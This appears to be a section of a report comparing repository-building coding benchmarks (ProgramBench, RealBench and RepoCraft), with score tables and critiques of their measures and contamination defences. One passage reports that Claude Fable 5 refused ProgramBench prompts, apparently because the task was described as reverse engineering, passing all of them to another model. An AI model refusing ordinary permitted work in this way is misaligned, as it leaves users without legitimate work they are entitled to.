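ProgramBench measures the structure of its source projects by directory depth and outside dependencies. Maximum directory depth, the number of folder levels down to the most deeply nested file, has a median of 3. (The paper counts `src/utils/parser.go` as depth 3 in one place and a project without folders as depth 0 in another, so some depths may be off by one.) The 171 repositories with a recognized manifest, a file listing the packages a project needs, declare a median of 17 outside packages, or 12 excluding those used only for development and testing.

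Neither directory depth nor package count measures dependency depth, which CodeFlowBench-Repo tries to measure. In the lending library, `fine` has a dependency depth of three, although the program keeps both files in one folder and uses no outside packages. Moving `calendar_rules.py` into a subfolder would increase the directory depth without adding a call. An outside package adds one to the package count whether the program uses it once or in every function.

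Package counts also depend on how a project is built. FFmpeg counts as having none because it has no recognized manifest.

A successful answer doesn't need the original's structure. Among answers that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median had 3 files and 1,173 lines of code, compared with 15 files and 3,068 lines in the originals. The models also wrote far fewer functions, so their call chains are probably shorter too, though the paper does not measure this. Some of the difference in size comes from missing features, and some from rewriting C programs in more compact languages such as Python.

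### From no solved tasks to fourteen

None of the nine models in the original paper resolved a task. The table shows the average share of tests passed by five of them, with the tasks grouped by a difficulty score:

$$\text{difficulty} = \log_{10}(\text{lines of code}) + \log_{10}(1 + \text{runtime packages}) - 2$$

For example, a program with 10,000 lines and nine packages scores 4 + 1 − 2 = 3, which puts it in the medium group.

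| Model | Easy (28 tasks) | Medium (143) | Hard (29) | Almost resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.8% | 52.1% | 25.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 53.3% | 24.7% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.1% | 48.8% | 28.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.9% | 39.9% | 18.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9% | 37.7% | 17.8% | 0% |

Scores fall steeply from easy to hard, but the formula combines code size with package count, so the table cannot show which of them matters. GPT-5.4 averaged 16 calls per task and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475, each out of a possible 1,000. GPT-5.4's low score may be partly due to its tendency to stop early.

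GPT-5.5 solved the first ProgramBench task within a week of the paper's release. It did so at two reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python, according to Lieret (2026) in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*. At the higher setting, it resolved one of the 200 tasks (0.5%) and almost resolved 27 (13.5%), as Doroshenko (2026) recorded in *AI Benchmark Digest* on 13 May.

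ProgramBench scores for Claude Fable 5 may largely measure the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that in independent tests Fable 5 refused some prompts and passed others to Opus 4.8, with a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench. The benchmark's instructions describe the task as reverse engineering, which may have triggered Fable 5's security safeguards.

By September 2026 the best models had probably solved more than a dozen tasks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes an unlabelled score of 7.0%, third among 66 models. The score seems to be for ProgramBench, and its margin of 1.81 points matches the standard error for 14 successes in 200 tasks. Fable 5.1 ran at maximum effort, while the models in the original paper used default settings, so part of the improvement may come from longer reasoning.

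### RealBench: building from a design

*RealBench* gives the model most of the program's design. Its 61 Python repositories date from December 2024 or later, have more than ten stars and come from the 20 most popular topics on PyPI. For each one, the model receives a written description of the project and two diagrams in UML, a standard notation for software designs, converted to text. The package diagram lists the modules, what each provides to the others, and which modules import which. The class diagram lists every class with its variables and methods, including each method's inputs, outputs and purpose.

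The team argues that professional developers often work from such designs. But a tool extracted these diagrams from the finished code, so they describe the reference solution exactly, including choices that a developer would normally make while programming. A plan made before the code would probably be less complete and contain some mistakes.

Programmers wrote the tests by hand, and a second programmer checked them. The test writers could adapt a project's existing tests and use GPT-4o for help. Some tests check a single function or method, and others check that a class's methods work together. Test coverage falls from 91% in the smallest repositories to 73% in the largest.

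Unlike ProgramBench's tests, RealBench's call functions by name, so the model needs the class diagram to know the names. When models wrote one file at a time, removing the diagram lowered the average pass rate from 16.3% to 4.1%. (The lower figure is from the paper's table; its text gives 3.6%.) RealBench concludes that detailed designs help models write correct code. That may be true, but a working program with different function names would also fail the tests, so the experiment cannot show how much the design itself helped.

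### Size or dependencies?

RealBench divides its repositories into four levels by size. The last two columns of the table show the average test pass rates of six models from 2024 and 2025, first when they wrote the whole repository in one answer and then when they wrote it file by file.

| Level | Lines of code | Repositories | Average files | Standalone functions | One answer | File by file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
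| 1 | under 500 | 14 | 2.9 | 70.59% | 25.5% | 21.8% |
| 2 | 500–1,000 | 17 | 6.2 | 36.93% | 7.3% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 1,000–2,000 | 20 | 3.6 | 45.16% | 16.4% | 23.9% |
| 4 | 2,000 or more | 10 | 22.6 | 26.23% | 5.8% | 13.4% |

According to the paper's introduction, pass rates fall from over 40% in the smallest repositories to under 15% in the largest. The 40% figure comes from a single model, DeepSeek-V3. Pass rates are also much lower at level 2 than at level 3, although level 2 repositories are smaller, so size alone cannot explain the results.

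Dependencies explain the scores better when the model writes everything in one answer. Standalone functions, meaning those that use no other code in the project, make up a larger share of level 3 than of level 2. Ranking the levels by that share gives the same order as ranking them by score, but so does ranking them from fewest files to most. Four levels are too few to tell these explanations apart.

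Length also matters. Writing one file at a time raised the average for level 4 from 5.8% to 13.4%, and DeepSeek-V3's score from 2.2% to 14.6%. The programs and their dependencies were the same, so part of the difficulty must have come from producing so much code at once. Level 4 also scored higher than level 2 with this method, despite having the smallest share of standalone functions.

Chance could also have affected the order. A single mistake, such as two files that import each other, can stop a program from starting, so that it fails most of its tests. In a level with ten repositories, one project can move a model's average by up to ten points. Comparing standalone functions with dependent ones inside the same repositories would separate the effect of dependencies from that of size much better.

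The scores are weak evidence of how current agents would perform, because the models could not run their code or correct their mistakes. The scores also barely differ between models. When writing file by file, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 18.7% over the four levels, and Qwen3-235B, a newer model more than 30 times as large, averaged 19.5%.

### RepoCraft's renamed projects

RealBench uses recent code to limit memorization, while RepoCraft renames six of the best-known Python projects. In *RPG*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce RepoCraft to test ZeroRepo, their system for planning and writing whole repositories. An agent must write an entire codebase from a general description of the project. The team then compares the codebase's features with the original's and checks it on 1,052 smaller tasks.

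| Real project | Name given to the agent |
|---|---|
| scikit-learn | MLKit-Py |
| pandas | TableKit |
| sympy | SymbolicMath |
| statsmodels | StatModeler |
| requests | HttpEasy |
| django | PyWebEngine |

Luo and colleagues also paraphrased the descriptions to reduce the effect of what models had seen in training. This stops a model from recalling a project by its name, but it offers little other protection. A Python library for working with tables of data resembles pandas whatever it is called, and a model trained on many copies of the pandas code can reuse its structure and methods without identifying it.

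The disguise that lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified went further by changing the names and layout of the code models had to read. RepoCraft's agents start with no code, so nothing prevents them from reproducing memorized code. Researchers could first ask a model which existing project each description resembles. If it usually named the right one, they could compare its results on the six projects with its results on similar libraries written after its training data ended.
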